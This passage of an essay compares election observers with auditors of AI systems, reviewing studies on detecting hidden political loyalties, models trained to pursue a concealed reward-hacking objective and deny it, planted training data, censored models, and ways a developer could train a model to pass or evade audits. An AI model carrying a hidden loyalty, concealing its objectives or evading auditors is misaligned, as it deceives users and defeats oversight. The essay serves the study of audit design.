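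The majority found that Mercer could see the whole process and would have needed to read the envelopes only to challenge individual ballots, which Pennsylvania law does not allow during the count. The campaign answered that it wanted evidence for challenging the process in court afterwards. On this narrow point the campaign seems right, because someone who can't object on the spot may still need to see the details to complain later.

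The board had respectable reasons for the fence: the pandemic, staff safety, ballot security, voters' privacy and speed. It also streamed the work live on YouTube. After the appeal judge's order, the board moved the fence to within six feet, kept it there under an agreement in a separate federal case, and continued the count. That suggests the original distance wasn't essential. A board with something to hide could give the same reasons for a fence much further back, and under the ruling an observer could insist on little more than a place in the room and a broad view of the work.

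Whether observers are present is also much easier to settle than whether they can see enough. In the federal case, the campaign claimed that votes were being counted with no Republicans there. When the judge pressed the campaign's lawyer, the lawyer first said it had "a nonzero number of people in the room", then admitted that its representatives were there. No equally simple question would have settled whether they could see enough.

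### Secret ballots and secret software

The secret ballot limits what observers may see, but they can still check the result. In postal voting, for example, the voter signs a declaration on an outer envelope and puts the ballot in a plain inner one. Officials check the declaration, separate the two envelopes, and only then take out the ballot. Observers can compare the number of accepted envelopes with the number of ballots and check which pile each ballot goes on, without learning how anyone voted.

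The protection can fail when the numbers are small. The OSCE wants election authorities to publish separate results for each voting method, unless so few people used a method that the results would reveal how they voted. European standards for electronic voting also require a voter's proof of having voted to be useless to anyone else, because a vote buyer could otherwise demand to see it.

The OSCE is much less tolerant of secrecy about election technology. It holds that elections belong to the voters, so a private agreement between a supplier and the state should not keep the technology secret. Its missions should not sign nondisclosure agreements to see documents or watch procedures, because doing so could prevent them from reporting independently.

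A mission that follows this rule and refuses to sign may see less, but it can partly rely on the body that inspects and certifies the equipment. The OSCE wants missions to check whether that body had full access, with nothing withheld on grounds of security or trade secrets, and whether it had enough time, money and independence to do the job.

AI developers also hold both kinds of secret. Users' conversations and personal details in training data resemble ballots, because disclosing them would harm individuals, and an auditor looking for a political loyalty rarely needs to know who those people are. The model's weights and training methods are more like a supplier's voting software, because secrecy protects the organisation under inspection.

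But a flat refusal to sign confidentiality agreements probably wouldn't work for AI auditors, because anyone who obtained a powerful model's leaked weights could run it and try to strip out its safeguards. An auditor could reasonably promise to keep the weights and training recipe secret, but promising to withhold the verdict, or the evidence needed to understand it, would defeat the purpose of the audit.

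### From questions to staff interviews

Black-box access gives an auditor roughly Mercer's view from behind the fence. The auditor can see the model's answers but not why it produced them. Even at this level, developers can allow more or less access. An ordinary chat window lets the user send messages and read the model's replies. Some services also let the user write the first words of a reply, which can elicit an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. Some let the user give the model raw text to continue without the usual chat format. A developer can also disclose the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which gives the auditor more information per question.

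An auditor with the weights can run the model as often as necessary, in any format, look at its internal computations, and train it further to see what changes.

Training data would show what the model learned from, including any planted examples. Training records show which files the developer used and in what order, how much computing power each stage took, and who approved it. Staff interviews might reveal that a superior asked someone to do something odd. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access at all these levels, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide.

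*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* is the closest test so far of whether questions alone are enough to reveal a hidden loyalty. The researchers gave auditors different amounts of advance knowledge about models trained to serve one politician. Black-box techniques found nothing until the auditors knew which politician it was, and little even then. Telling them the activation condition without the name didn't help. Another AI model that screened samples of the training data did pick out planted examples, even among a much larger quantity of harmless text.

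The researchers did not test white-box methods, and they warn that an attacker could write training data that gets past this kind of screening. Still, the experiment gives one reason to think rival parties would help a loyalty audit, since they would arrive with names of people they suspected, and knowing the name made detection somewhat easier. But a party that could only ask the model questions would often be unable to confirm a correct suspicion.

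### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an experiment that gave some auditors deeper access. They trained a language model to pursue the objective of reward hacking and to conceal it. Reward hacking means earning high marks in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without doing what the scorer intended. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. According to FAI, only the teams with the weights and the training data succeeded.

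One technique that could recover the objective used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. People can label many of these with a topic or idea. An auditor can see which features are active while the model answers and investigate the suspicious ones. Direct questioning did not work at all under realistic conditions, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

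Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs less access. A chat model learns from conversations between a user and an assistant. If the auditor makes the model write the user's next message, the output may reveal information that the model has learned to withhold when it writes as the assistant.

The result is encouraging for auditors with deep access, but only four teams took part, and they all investigated the same model. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show which mattered more. Reward hacking may also influence many kinds of answers, whereas a loyalty to one senator might affect only a handful of topics, leaving much less for an auditor to notice.

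### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI investigator and gave it many more models to examine. They trained four versions of a model for each of 14 hidden behaviours, 56 in total. One behaviour, called "Secret Loyalty", was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

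To instil the behaviours, the researchers trained some models on example conversations in which the assistant behaved as intended, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, either by showing it examples of successful concealment or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

The investigator, itself a language model, could chat with each target and use one extra tool at a time. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

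With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0 percent with the best tool, in which a second AI model wrote a large batch of varied text openings and the target continued them as raw text. With similar batches, the rate was 53.2 percent when the target wrote the user's messages and 51.6 percent when it continued a reply that somebody else had begun. Without the second model to write the batches, the same three techniques were no better than chatting, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where raw text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

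White-box tools did worse than these batches. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger concealment training, they made the investigator slightly less successful than with chat alone. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

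AuditBench's setup may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of the four human teams, among whom the auditors with the weights did better. The investigator in AuditBench was a fairly small model with a limited budget, and several of its white-box tools showed only what happened inside the target during 50 generic prompts. A preference for Russia that appears only in policy discussions may leave little trace when the model is discussing something else. AuditBench also did not test how well the investigator would have done with access to the training data.

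The batches of raw text may have been a poor substitute for that data. They helped most on models that had learned from documents, where raw text completion succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs, presumably because the models reproduced similar text. In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. When the investigator made it write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then used a matched control, comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies, and uncovered the favouritism in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the model had learned it. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour. An auditor with access to the training files could have noticed the many Anthropic researchers by reading them.

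How a model was trained mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On the hardest kind, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone hiding a loyalty would presumably choose the training method that auditors find most difficult. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours added by brief extra training may be easier to find than those spread more widely through a model.

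Allowing ten guesses also makes the test too lenient for political audits. An auditor who names ten politicians a model might secretly serve, and is right about only one, has falsely accused the other nine. In a real audit, the auditor would have to settle on one name and show enough evidence to convince people who didn't want to believe it.

### Models that censor on behalf of a state

Test models that researchers build to hide information may hide it differently from real models. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* by studying models that Chinese companies had already released. These models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or make false statements about them. They sometimes answer correctly, though, so they evidently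 have the information.

The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and, for the final test, kept the 90 on which Alibaba's Qwen3 model was least accurate. To make an answer key, they asked an uncensored model each question 20 times, kept the facts it gave at least three times, and had another model verify them. This produced more than 1,500 facts. They then tried different ways to get truthful answers from two Qwen3 models, and counted how many of the facts the answers mentioned or contradicted.

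Three methods worked most reliably. The simplest was to show the model 16 examples of truthful answers on other subjects before asking the question. Another was to have it continue raw text without the chat format. In one version, the text described a censored Chinese AI's answer and then introduced an "Unbiased AI", whose answer the model had to write. The third was to train the model further on examples of honesty unrelated to China. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. None of the methods got rid of all the false answers.

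The researchers also asked a censored model to judge whether its own answers were false, and it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. A white-box check, which looked for signs of falsehood in the model's internal activity, was about as accurate and took less compute.

These results show that auditors can get past some real political training, and that they don't always need the weights, since they can show a model truthful examples through a chat window. But the researchers knew which state's interests were at stake and which topics to ask about, and they had an answer key. An auditor who suspects that a model favours a particular senator may have none of these advantages. If the model always lists the senator's proposal first, or describes a rival's scandal in a little more detail, every sentence may still be true, and a method that catches falsehoods would find nothing.

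### The developer's reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons not to hand all of this over, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) goes through them. The weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief could misuse them. Details of a model's design and training would help competitors, because better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for the same performance. Training data is expensive to assemble and may contain personal information that a company cannot legally share. Anyone who knows exactly how a model's safeguards work will find it easier to defeat them.

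Companies may also have less respectable reasons for limiting what auditors see. A company may keep its training data secret because it fears copyright claims or has mishandled people's information. It may be vague about which version of a model the auditors are testing so that it can show them a well-behaved version and sell a different one. An auditor can't easily tell whether a company is protecting trade secrets or hiding something, just as nobody in Philadelphia could have judged the board's motives from where it put its fence.

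Auditors also have information to protect, because a developer that sees their test questions can train the model to pass. Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. They argue that current arrangements for outside evaluation neglect the auditor's need for privacy.

That half is especially important in a loyalty audit. When auditors send questions through the developer's service, the developer can record them. If the questions keep swapping one politician's name for another's, the developer will soon know whom the auditors suspect. A guilty developer could then train the model to behave perfectly whenever that name appears in a test. Party agents at a count don't have this problem, because an official who knows what the agents are looking for still can't change the ballots in front of them.

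*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes supervised access to give auditors the information they need without leaks. A few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If some information is too sensitive even for them to see, an AI system could summarise or analyse it for them. The auditors would then give the board a full report and publish a shortened one. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

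On-site inspection seems a sensible compromise, as long as the agreement doesn't cover the auditors' conclusions. The AI summaries are a worse idea. If the developer supplies the model that writes them, that model could have the same hidden loyalty as the one being inspected. The auditors would need to bring their own model or use one that both sides had reason to trust.

The proposal sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels aren't feasible yet. This is a problem for a loyalty audit because the people who run the company are among the main suspects. The audits would also focus on misuse, unintended behaviour, security and social harms such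 as addiction. A loyalty that the developer put in deliberately doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so the audits would need another category to cover it.

### The access a loyalty audit needs

Auditors need to be able to run the model itself, with input in any format and as often as they like, without the developer reading their questions. A locked-down computer on the company's premises would be enough, without handing over the weights, if the auditors controlled what it recorded. They would need this access even if they didn't use white-box tools, which have a mixed record so far. Several of the most productive techniques only require the model to continue text, but a developer can block them in its public service.

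Auditors also need to search the training data, including data from the later stages that shape the model's manner and opinions. The evidence for this is limited but consistent. Screening the data exposed planted examples that questioning the finished model missed, and the human teams that succeeded had access to the data. Auditors would rarely need to know whose personal information the data contained, so the developer could first remove the names of private individuals, but it would have to leave in the names of politicians, parties and companies.

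Auditors need training records as well as the training data, because a dishonest developer could leave out the incriminating files. Auditors could use the records to check whether the files they received account for all the training the developer carried out, just as election officials check the number of ballots against the number of voters. However, a developer willing to plant a loyalty might also falsify the records.

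Staff interviews require few resources, and an employee may reveal something that no file contains, but none of these experiments tested interviews. They would be least useful in Forethought's coup scenario, where AI systems have replaced the staff who might have talked.

Auditors would also need some version of the party agent's right to object. If they find something odd, they must be able to ask for more data or run an unplanned test, and the developer must respond. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports this by recommending that auditors be free to choose their own methods and change the scope of their work as problems emerge. An auditor limited to tests agreed in advance is in Mercer's position, able to watch the work but not to look more closely at anything suspicious.

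A developer may refuse most of this access and offer a chat window instead. Auditors can still use it to learn something about open bias, and they might catch a poorly hidden loyalty. But they should probably decline to say whether the model has a hidden loyalty, much as ODIHR rejected Azerbaijan's terms for observing its 2015 election.

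## What happens when rival observers are both present

A party agent can get a doubtful ballot counted for the wrong candidate as well as the right one. Lawmakers accept this risk because the other side can send an agent too. If the two push in opposite directions, their efforts should roughly cancel out and leave a fair count. Economists and political scientists have tested this idea in Latin America, where some election records show the result at each polling station and which parties had someone there.

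### Sorting voters by surname

Comparing polling stations where a party had an agent with those where it had none gives a badly wrong estimate of the agents' effect. Agents are usually volunteers, and a party has more volunteers where it is popular, so it will do well where it has agents even if they do nothing.

The way Peru assigns voters to rooms helps avoid this problem. Most Peruvians vote in schools, and the election authority divides each school's voters among its classrooms, mainly in alphabetical order by surname. Someone called Flores might vote in one room and someone called Quispe in another. As long as surnames don't predict political opinions within a neighbourhood, the two rooms should produce nearly the same result. If, across thousands of schools, a party does slightly better in rooms where it has an agent than in rooms at the same school where it doesn't, the agents are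 the likely cause.

Pardo used this method to study the Peruvian runoffs of 2011, 2016 and 2021 in *The Effect of Partisan Poll Watchers in Presidential Runoff Elections*. Party agents in Peru sign the tally sheet and write down which party sent them, and the election authority puts scans of the sheets online. Pardo took the names, parties and times from the scans and matched them to the results from about 258,000 classrooms.

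The eventual winner's margin was 10.75 percentage points better in rooms where only the winner had an agent than in rooms with no agents. This obvious comparison is misleading, because the difference fell to about half a point when Pardo compared rooms within the same school.

Even with alphabetical order, a party could look up the first-round results and send its agents to the rooms where it expected to do well, because the same people vote in the same room in both rounds. Pardo therefore adjusted for the runoff result predicted from each room's first-round votes. He also tested whether agents tended to turn up in rooms where their party was predicted to do better, and found almost no sign that they did.

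### Peru's close runoffs

The winner's margin grew by 0.31 percentage points when the winning party had the only agent in the room, and shrank by 0.38 points when the losing party did. With both agents present, the estimated effect was -0.01 points, give or take just under 0.1.

Most of this probably happens in arguments over individual ballots. A voter might circle a party's symbol instead of crossing it, or mark the candidate's photograph instead of the symbol. The poll workers, whom the election authority picks from the room's own voters, decide whether the vote is valid, and an agent can try to persuade them. With both agents present, the share of ballots that the poll workers rejected fell by 0.08 percentage points. The count also took 1.27 minutes longer, or 3.4 percent of the average. Turnout and the number of blank ballots hardly changed, so agents probably weren't adding votes or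 filling in blank ballots. Pardo concludes that they mostly influenced the result by legitimate means.

Calling a lone agent's influence "legitimate" seems a little generous. A lone agent from the winning party raised that party's share by 0.16 points and lowered the rival's by the same amount, while the number of rejected ballots stayed about the same. That is what we would expect if the agent persuaded poll workers to be lenient with one party's doubtful ballots and strict with the other's. Each decision might be defensible, but together they would favour one side. Counts with a lone agent took no longer, presumably because nobody was there to argue back. Pardo accepts that the data can't show whether agents correct mistakes or introduce a bias, and nobody can check, because Peruvian poll workers destroy the ballots after counting them.

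The comparison is also with rooms that had no agents, so on average two rival agents produced the same margin as none. Peru's poll workers rarely belong to a party, so there may have been little bias for the agents to correct, and the second agent was useful mainly as protection against the first. This is a good reason to insist that if one side has an agent, the other should too. It is much weaker evidence that two agents could restrain dishonest officials, who are the counterpart of a developer that has planted a loyalty in the AI system being audited.

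Pardo points out that the effect of a lone agent was larger than the national margin in 2016 and 2021, when the winner was about 0.2 points ahead. A party with agents in every room could therefore have changed the result if its rival had none. But few rooms had an agent from only one side. In 2021 the winning party had the only agent in 5.1 percent of rooms and the losing party in 12.9 percent. Multiplying these shares by the estimated effects gives a national shift of about 0.03 points towards the loser, far too little to change the result.

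The parties seem to have understood this. Both had agents in 34 percent of rooms. Pardo calculates that they would have overlapped in only 23 percent if each had ignored where the other's agents were. If they had matched each other wherever possible, the figure would have been 35 percent.

### Missing ballot papers in Argentina, and Mexico's protective agents

*Who monitors the monitor?* (Casas, Diaz and Trindade, 2017) studied Argentina's 2011 national elections and found that an agent's presence raised the vote count of the agent's party by 1.5 percent on average, and by up to 6 percent for some parties. These are percentages of the party's own votes, so a party with 100 votes in a room would gain one or two on average. The figures aren't directly comparable with those from Peru, which are in points of margin.

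In Argentina's 2011 elections, each party supplied its own ballot papers and left them in a closed classroom, where voters picked one and put it in an envelope. Casas, Díaz and Trindade (2014) explained in an earlier working paper that each party's agent had to keep the party's pile stocked. If a party had no agent, a voter or a rival's agent could steal its papers, and its supporters might be unable to vote for it. In 2013, missing ballot papers accounted for 73 percent of the complaints on one Argentine organisation's website.

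Casas and his coauthors call the agents' effect a bias. But an agent who stops a rival from stealing ballot papers brings the result closer to what the voters wanted, and in that case the rooms without an agent are the biased ones. A study that only measures the difference between rooms with and without an agent can't show which results were biased.

Argentina is also a poor place to test whether rival agents cancel out each other's effects. Seven parties had presidential candidates, so there were too many combinations of agents to compare. A Peruvian runoff has only four: agents from neither side, one side, the other side, or both.

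In *Partisan Poll Watchers and Electoral Manipulation*, Ascencio and Rueda (2019) studied elections to the lower house of Mexico's Congress. They found that parties did better where they had representatives, and think the representatives were at least partly responsible. They also modeled how parties decide where to send representatives, and estimated that parties send them where they expect their opponents to do the same. This suggests the representatives are there mainly for protection, even though they often take part in irregularities.

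Pardo describes one way Mexican agents may do this. Officials read out voters' names as they arrive, so an agent can track who has voted, and turnout rises when agents are present. Tracking voters would be useful to a party that had paid people to turn up. If both parties were paying people, neither agent would have much reason to complain about the other.

### Paraguay's empty chairs

Under Paraguayan law, each of the three largest parties in the legislature can supply one of the three poll workers who count the votes at every voting table. In 2018 these were the Liberal party, a left-wing alliance called Frente Guasu, and the Colorado party, which had ruled during the 1954–1989 dictatorship. Any party could also send an agent to watch.

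On election day, more than a third of the registered poll workers did not take their places. If no registered substitute was available, any voter at the polling station could fill the vacancy, and the person who did was usually a Colorado or a Liberal. Frente Guasu lost many of its poll worker positions this way.

Duarte and Carrizosa (2023), in *Getting a Seat at the (Electoral) Table*, matched the identity numbers on the tally sheets with party membership records to find out who had actually counted the votes. They then compared tables within the same polling station, where Paraguay also sorts voters alphabetically. Their baseline was a table with one Colorado, one Liberal and one person from neither party.

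When a second Colorado took the third chair, the Colorado share of the vote rose by 0.51 percentage points, while the Liberals lost 0.38 and the smaller parties together lost 0.13. When a second Liberal took it, the Liberals gained 0.21 points, the smaller parties lost 0.17, and the Colorado share hardly changed. These effects are small, but Duarte and Carrizosa estimate that one seat on a regional council would have gone to the Liberals instead of the Colorados if every table had been balanced.

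In most of the country, the same three people counted separate ballots for six offices. The races for president and governor each had one winner, while the other four elected several people in proportion to the votes. If two big parties agree to split a small party's votes evenly in a presidential race, the gap between them stays the same, so neither has much to gain. In a senate race, the same deal could give both of them more seats.

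The results fit this reasoning. At tables with two Colorados and a Liberal, the other parties' share fell by 0.29 points more in proportional races than in single-winner races, where there was no clear fall. The Liberals also seem to have lost less to their Colorado colleagues in proportional races, though the evidence for this is weaker. Duarte and Carrizosa interpret the pattern as collusion between the two big parties, and call the evidence suggestive.

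Nobody saw the poll workers make a deal, and proportional races have more parties on the ballot, which gives tired poll workers more chances to make mistakes that hurt parties with nobody there to object. Still, some small-party supporters were sure that somebody had taken their votes. One newspaper columnist who had voted for a party representing indigenous people looked up his table's result and found that the party had no votes. Paraguay threw the paper ballots away after the count, so he couldn't prove that his vote was missing.

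Duarte and Carrizosa conclude that rival parties can keep each other honest only if they are about equally able to fill their seats. Equality between the two biggest parties, the Colorados and the Liberals, would not have been enough, because their representatives could still agree to cheat a third party. The third party needed its own representative in the third seat.

### Why opponents might bring out the truth

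Economic theory helps explain when rivals should be useful. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) considered a person who must decide using evidence from people who care about the outcome. These people can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

If there is only one interested party, the decision maker should treat missing evidence as bad news. A party with good evidence will then show it, to avoid looking like one that has none. But this only works if the decision maker knows what the party wants and what evidence it could have shown.

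With two opposed parties, even a naive decision maker can get the right answer without working out anyone's motives. Suppose she is about to make a mistake because she hasn't seen some evidence. If the mistake helps one side and hurts the other, the side it hurts will produce the evidence.

For this to work, somebody in the room must have the evidence, she must be able to check it, and every possible mistake must hurt somebody who is there to object. A disputed ballot between two candidates meets all three conditions, because it is lying on the table in front of both agents and one of them will lose if the officials get it wrong. In Paraguay, nobody at the table had a reason to object when officials took votes from an absent party.

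Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) is about evidence that takes work to find. An organisation might hire one investigator to look for arguments both for and against a proposal. It can't see how hard she works, so it bases her pay on the decision her evidence leads to. If she finds a strong argument in favour, the decision changes and she earns her reward. If she then finds an equally strong argument against, the two cancel out, the organisation does what it would have done had she found nothing, and she loses the reward. She therefore has an incentive to stop looking once she has found the first argument.

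Two advocates don't have this problem, because each gets paid for winning and keeps looking for evidence for their own side. But each will also hide whatever hurts their case, so the other has to be able to find it. The argument also assumes that both sides can afford to search and that the organisation can't pay for each useful fact instead.

Rival parties inspecting an AI system would be in a much worse position than two agents looking at the same ballot, because neither would start out knowing what was in the weights. Milgrom and Roberts's argument therefore doesn't help much until somebody has found evidence. The argument about advocates is more useful, since parties would have a strong incentive to keep looking. A neutral auditor who found that a model was soft on both a Republican governor and a Democratic senator might be tempted to call it balanced. Auditors from the two parties would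 each report one of these cases, and both could be hidden loyalties.

The evidence from Peru has limited relevance to inspecting AI systems. A party agent at a count can change the result by persuading an official to accept a ballot, so a second agent is needed to push back. A party's auditor who can only run tests doesn't change the model, so a rival has no similar influence to cancel. Rival auditors would still need to check each other's claims, but they would contribute most to the choice of what to test.

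### A longer list of suspects

A neutral auditor with a limited budget would probably test for loyalty to the president, the main party leaders, a few foreign governments and the developer's chief executive. The parties could suggest other people the auditor had never heard of. Democrats in one state might know that a local businessman had invested in the developer and was planning to run for governor. Republicans might know that a senior engineer used to work for a senator from the other party. Most of these suspicions would be wrong, but the auditor could test them.

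Names alone won't solve the problem, since knowing the principal helped the auditors in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* only a little.

Parties would also leave out some of the most important names. Neither would name its own leader, though its rival would. A bigger problem is that neither would name a principal both want to protect, such as a donor to both campaigns or a developer whose products both use. They might also not care about a model that quietly steered voters away from third parties, a situation Paraguay's small parties would recognise. A sensible inspection would therefore let smaller parties and civic groups nominate suspects too, and the neutral auditor would keep its own list.

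### Changing only the name

Once inspectors suspect that a model is loyal to a particular politician, the natural test is to repeat the same prompts with a comparable politician's name. AI companies already use a version of this to test for open political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of work from opposite political positions, such as an essay in favour of one party's healthcare policy and an essay in favour of the other's. An AI model then grades whether the tested model engaged equally well with both requests, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused.

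On even-handedness, the main measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96. Two of Anthropic's own Claude models scored 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic regards the top four as about the same. It also warns that it mainly tested American politics, looked at only one reply to each prompt and could not set up every company's model in exactly the same way.

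A high score on this test is weak evidence against a hidden loyalty. If a model were completely one-sided on one topic out of 150 and fair on the rest, its average would fall by less than a percentage point, about the same as the gap between Anthropic's two models. The test also changes the political side of the request, which changes the arguments the model has to make. An auditor looking for loyalty to one senator would change only the name and report the results for that senator separately.

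Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They asked models to argue for and against matched subjects, including Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, using the same wording for both. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but refused to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead. An AI judge then looked for differences in framing, such as caveats that appear on only one side. Phan and colleagues argue that each choice may be defensible and that the bias is "only detectable in aggregate".

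No model from a leading company scored above 47.4 percent on their measure of balanced framing. A few months earlier, most leading models had scored above 90 percent on Anthropic's test. The two tests used different versions of the models, but the size of the gap suggests a score depends heavily on what the grader counts as a difference. Anthropic makes the same point, noting that hardly any model would pass if the test required words like "although" to appear in the same place in both answers.

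Phan and colleagues also used matched pairs to train Qwen3-14B, a small open model. With about 500 prompts for each of two goals, they raised its score for balanced framing from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, higher than any of the leading models scored. A developer could use this training to reduce overt bias, or to get a model with a hidden loyalty past the auditors' test.

Choosing pairs of politicians to compare is also difficult. Obama and Reagan led different parties in different decades, and only one of them is alive. If a model is more critical of a senator with a fraud conviction than of one without, the difference may reflect the conviction rather than political loyalty. Auditors can partly avoid this problem by inventing an allegation and attaching it to each name in turn, but the model may still rate the allegation as more likely for one of them.

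Rival parties could help the auditor by objecting to comparisons that made their own politicians look worse, much as party agents object to doubtful ballots. The auditor could then drop any comparison the parties couldn't agree on. But each party should have a limited number of objections. Otherwise, a party whose politician the AI system was secretly loyal to could reject every comparison that might expose the loyalty.

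### Four hundred tests for each name

To see how strong the evidence would have to be, suppose an auditor asks a model to prepare 400 briefings about politician A and 400 matching ones about politician B. Each briefing gives the model a chance to offer improper partisan help, such as leaving out an unfavourable poll. The model gives such help in 24 of the briefings about A (6 percent) and 12 of those about B (3 percent).

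That is twice as often, which sounds bad. To see whether it could be luck, the auditor first combines the two groups. The model gave partisan help in 36 of 800 tests, or 4.5 percent. If it treated both politicians alike, the gap between two groups of 400 would still vary by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of that variation) of:

√(0.045 × 0.955 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.0147

The observed gap of 0.03 is about 2.05 times its standard error, which gives a z score of about 2.05. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, so the result just passes the usual 5 percent test.

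This calculation assumes that the 800 answers are independent. If the auditor had written only 40 tasks and run each one ten times, a few odd tasks could produce most of the difference, and the evidence would be weaker than it looked. The 24 cases would also be worth reading, because if nearly all of them were about one subject, such as a bill that A was sponsoring, the auditor might have found the activation condition.

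Suppose the auditor does the same for 50 suspects, comparing each with a similar politician. Even if the model has no hidden loyalty, about 2.5 of the comparisons will be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 percent. Each party could then publicise the false alarms that involved its opponents.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5 percent by 50 gives 0.1 percent for each suspect, which requires a z score of about 3.3. The result for A then no longer counts as evidence of a loyalty. If the true rates are 6 and 3 percent, the auditor would need about 1,600 tests per name to have an 80 percent chance of meeting this threshold, or 160,000 answers for 50 suspects and 50 comparable politicians. A model can easily produce that many answers, but people could not read them all.

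The auditor could instead use the first 400 tests as a screen and run new ones on anyone who looked suspicious. Only about one false alarm in twenty would be flagged again in a second round at the 5 percent level. But the first round would flag a real loyalty of this size only about half the time.

Cutting the list from 50 suspects to ten would let the auditor use a looser threshold and reduce the total number of answers needed to about 25,000. So extra suspects are useful only if the parties choose them carefully. Each party should get a few nominations and submit them before testing begins. Otherwise a party could wait for the results, see which opponent had done well by chance, and claim to have suspected that person all along.

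### Republicans and Democrats as judges

Somebody also has to decide which answers count as partisan help. Anthropic used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the main grader. In judging even-handedness, it agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of a sample of pairs. In a similar comparison involving human graders, agreement was only 85 percent. Models may grade more consistently than people, but consistent grades can still be wrong.

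In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models used as graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A politician's supporters would surely notice if they asked a model for a speech and got a polite answer without one.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that companies shouldn't use their own models to grade themselves on political bias. A model may not recognise a bias it shares, and the public has little reason to trust the result. Hall has also found that models' ratings of bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He discloses that Meta pays him to advise it on matters he says are unrelated to this research.

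In the Stanford study of perceived slant, Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers for slant (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models. Republicans saw a stronger slant, and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven.

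The Democrats' ratings are the more persuasive part of this result. We would expect Republicans to complain about left-wing answers whether or not they had reason to. Democrats had no obvious motive to say that the models leaned their way, so their agreement is like a party agent admitting that a doubtful ballot belongs to the other candidate. But the raters judged how the answers seemed to them, and an answer can seem slanted because the facts favour one side.

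People with opposing views can also agree on what a fair answer looks like. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. They grouped people by their position on each issue rather than by party. They define the most neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally, provided no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less.

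Every issue had at least one answer that most people on both sides could accept. The best were usually answers with a short paragraph for each side, and the two sides' approval of these differed by less than 5 percent on average. People approved of them almost as much as they did of answers that took their own side. The models' ordinary answers, except for Grok's, tended to please liberals more. In Hall's survey from the summer of 2025, Grok had come out as the most left-leaning model, so either the model had changed or the two methods were measuring different things.

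These studies suggest that a panel of Republican and Democratic graders could work, but they tested something easier than a loyalty audit, because their participants were members of the public with little at stake. A grader who worked for a party would know that a guilty verdict could damage an opponent, and might behave like a party agent in a Peruvian classroom with no rival present. Both sides could also approve an answer that left out one senator's scandal, because neither would notice the omission without seeing the matching answer about someone else.

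With matched controls, the auditor can replace each politician's name with a blank before the graders read the answers. A Democrat and a Republican could then decide whether a briefing had left out the bad poll without knowing whom the omission helped. Election officials can't use this safeguard in a ballot count, because they have to see which candidate's name is marked. A grader may still recognise a politician from the details, so the auditor should use the same invented details for both names wherever possible.

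## Watching a sample, and misconduct that moves out of sight

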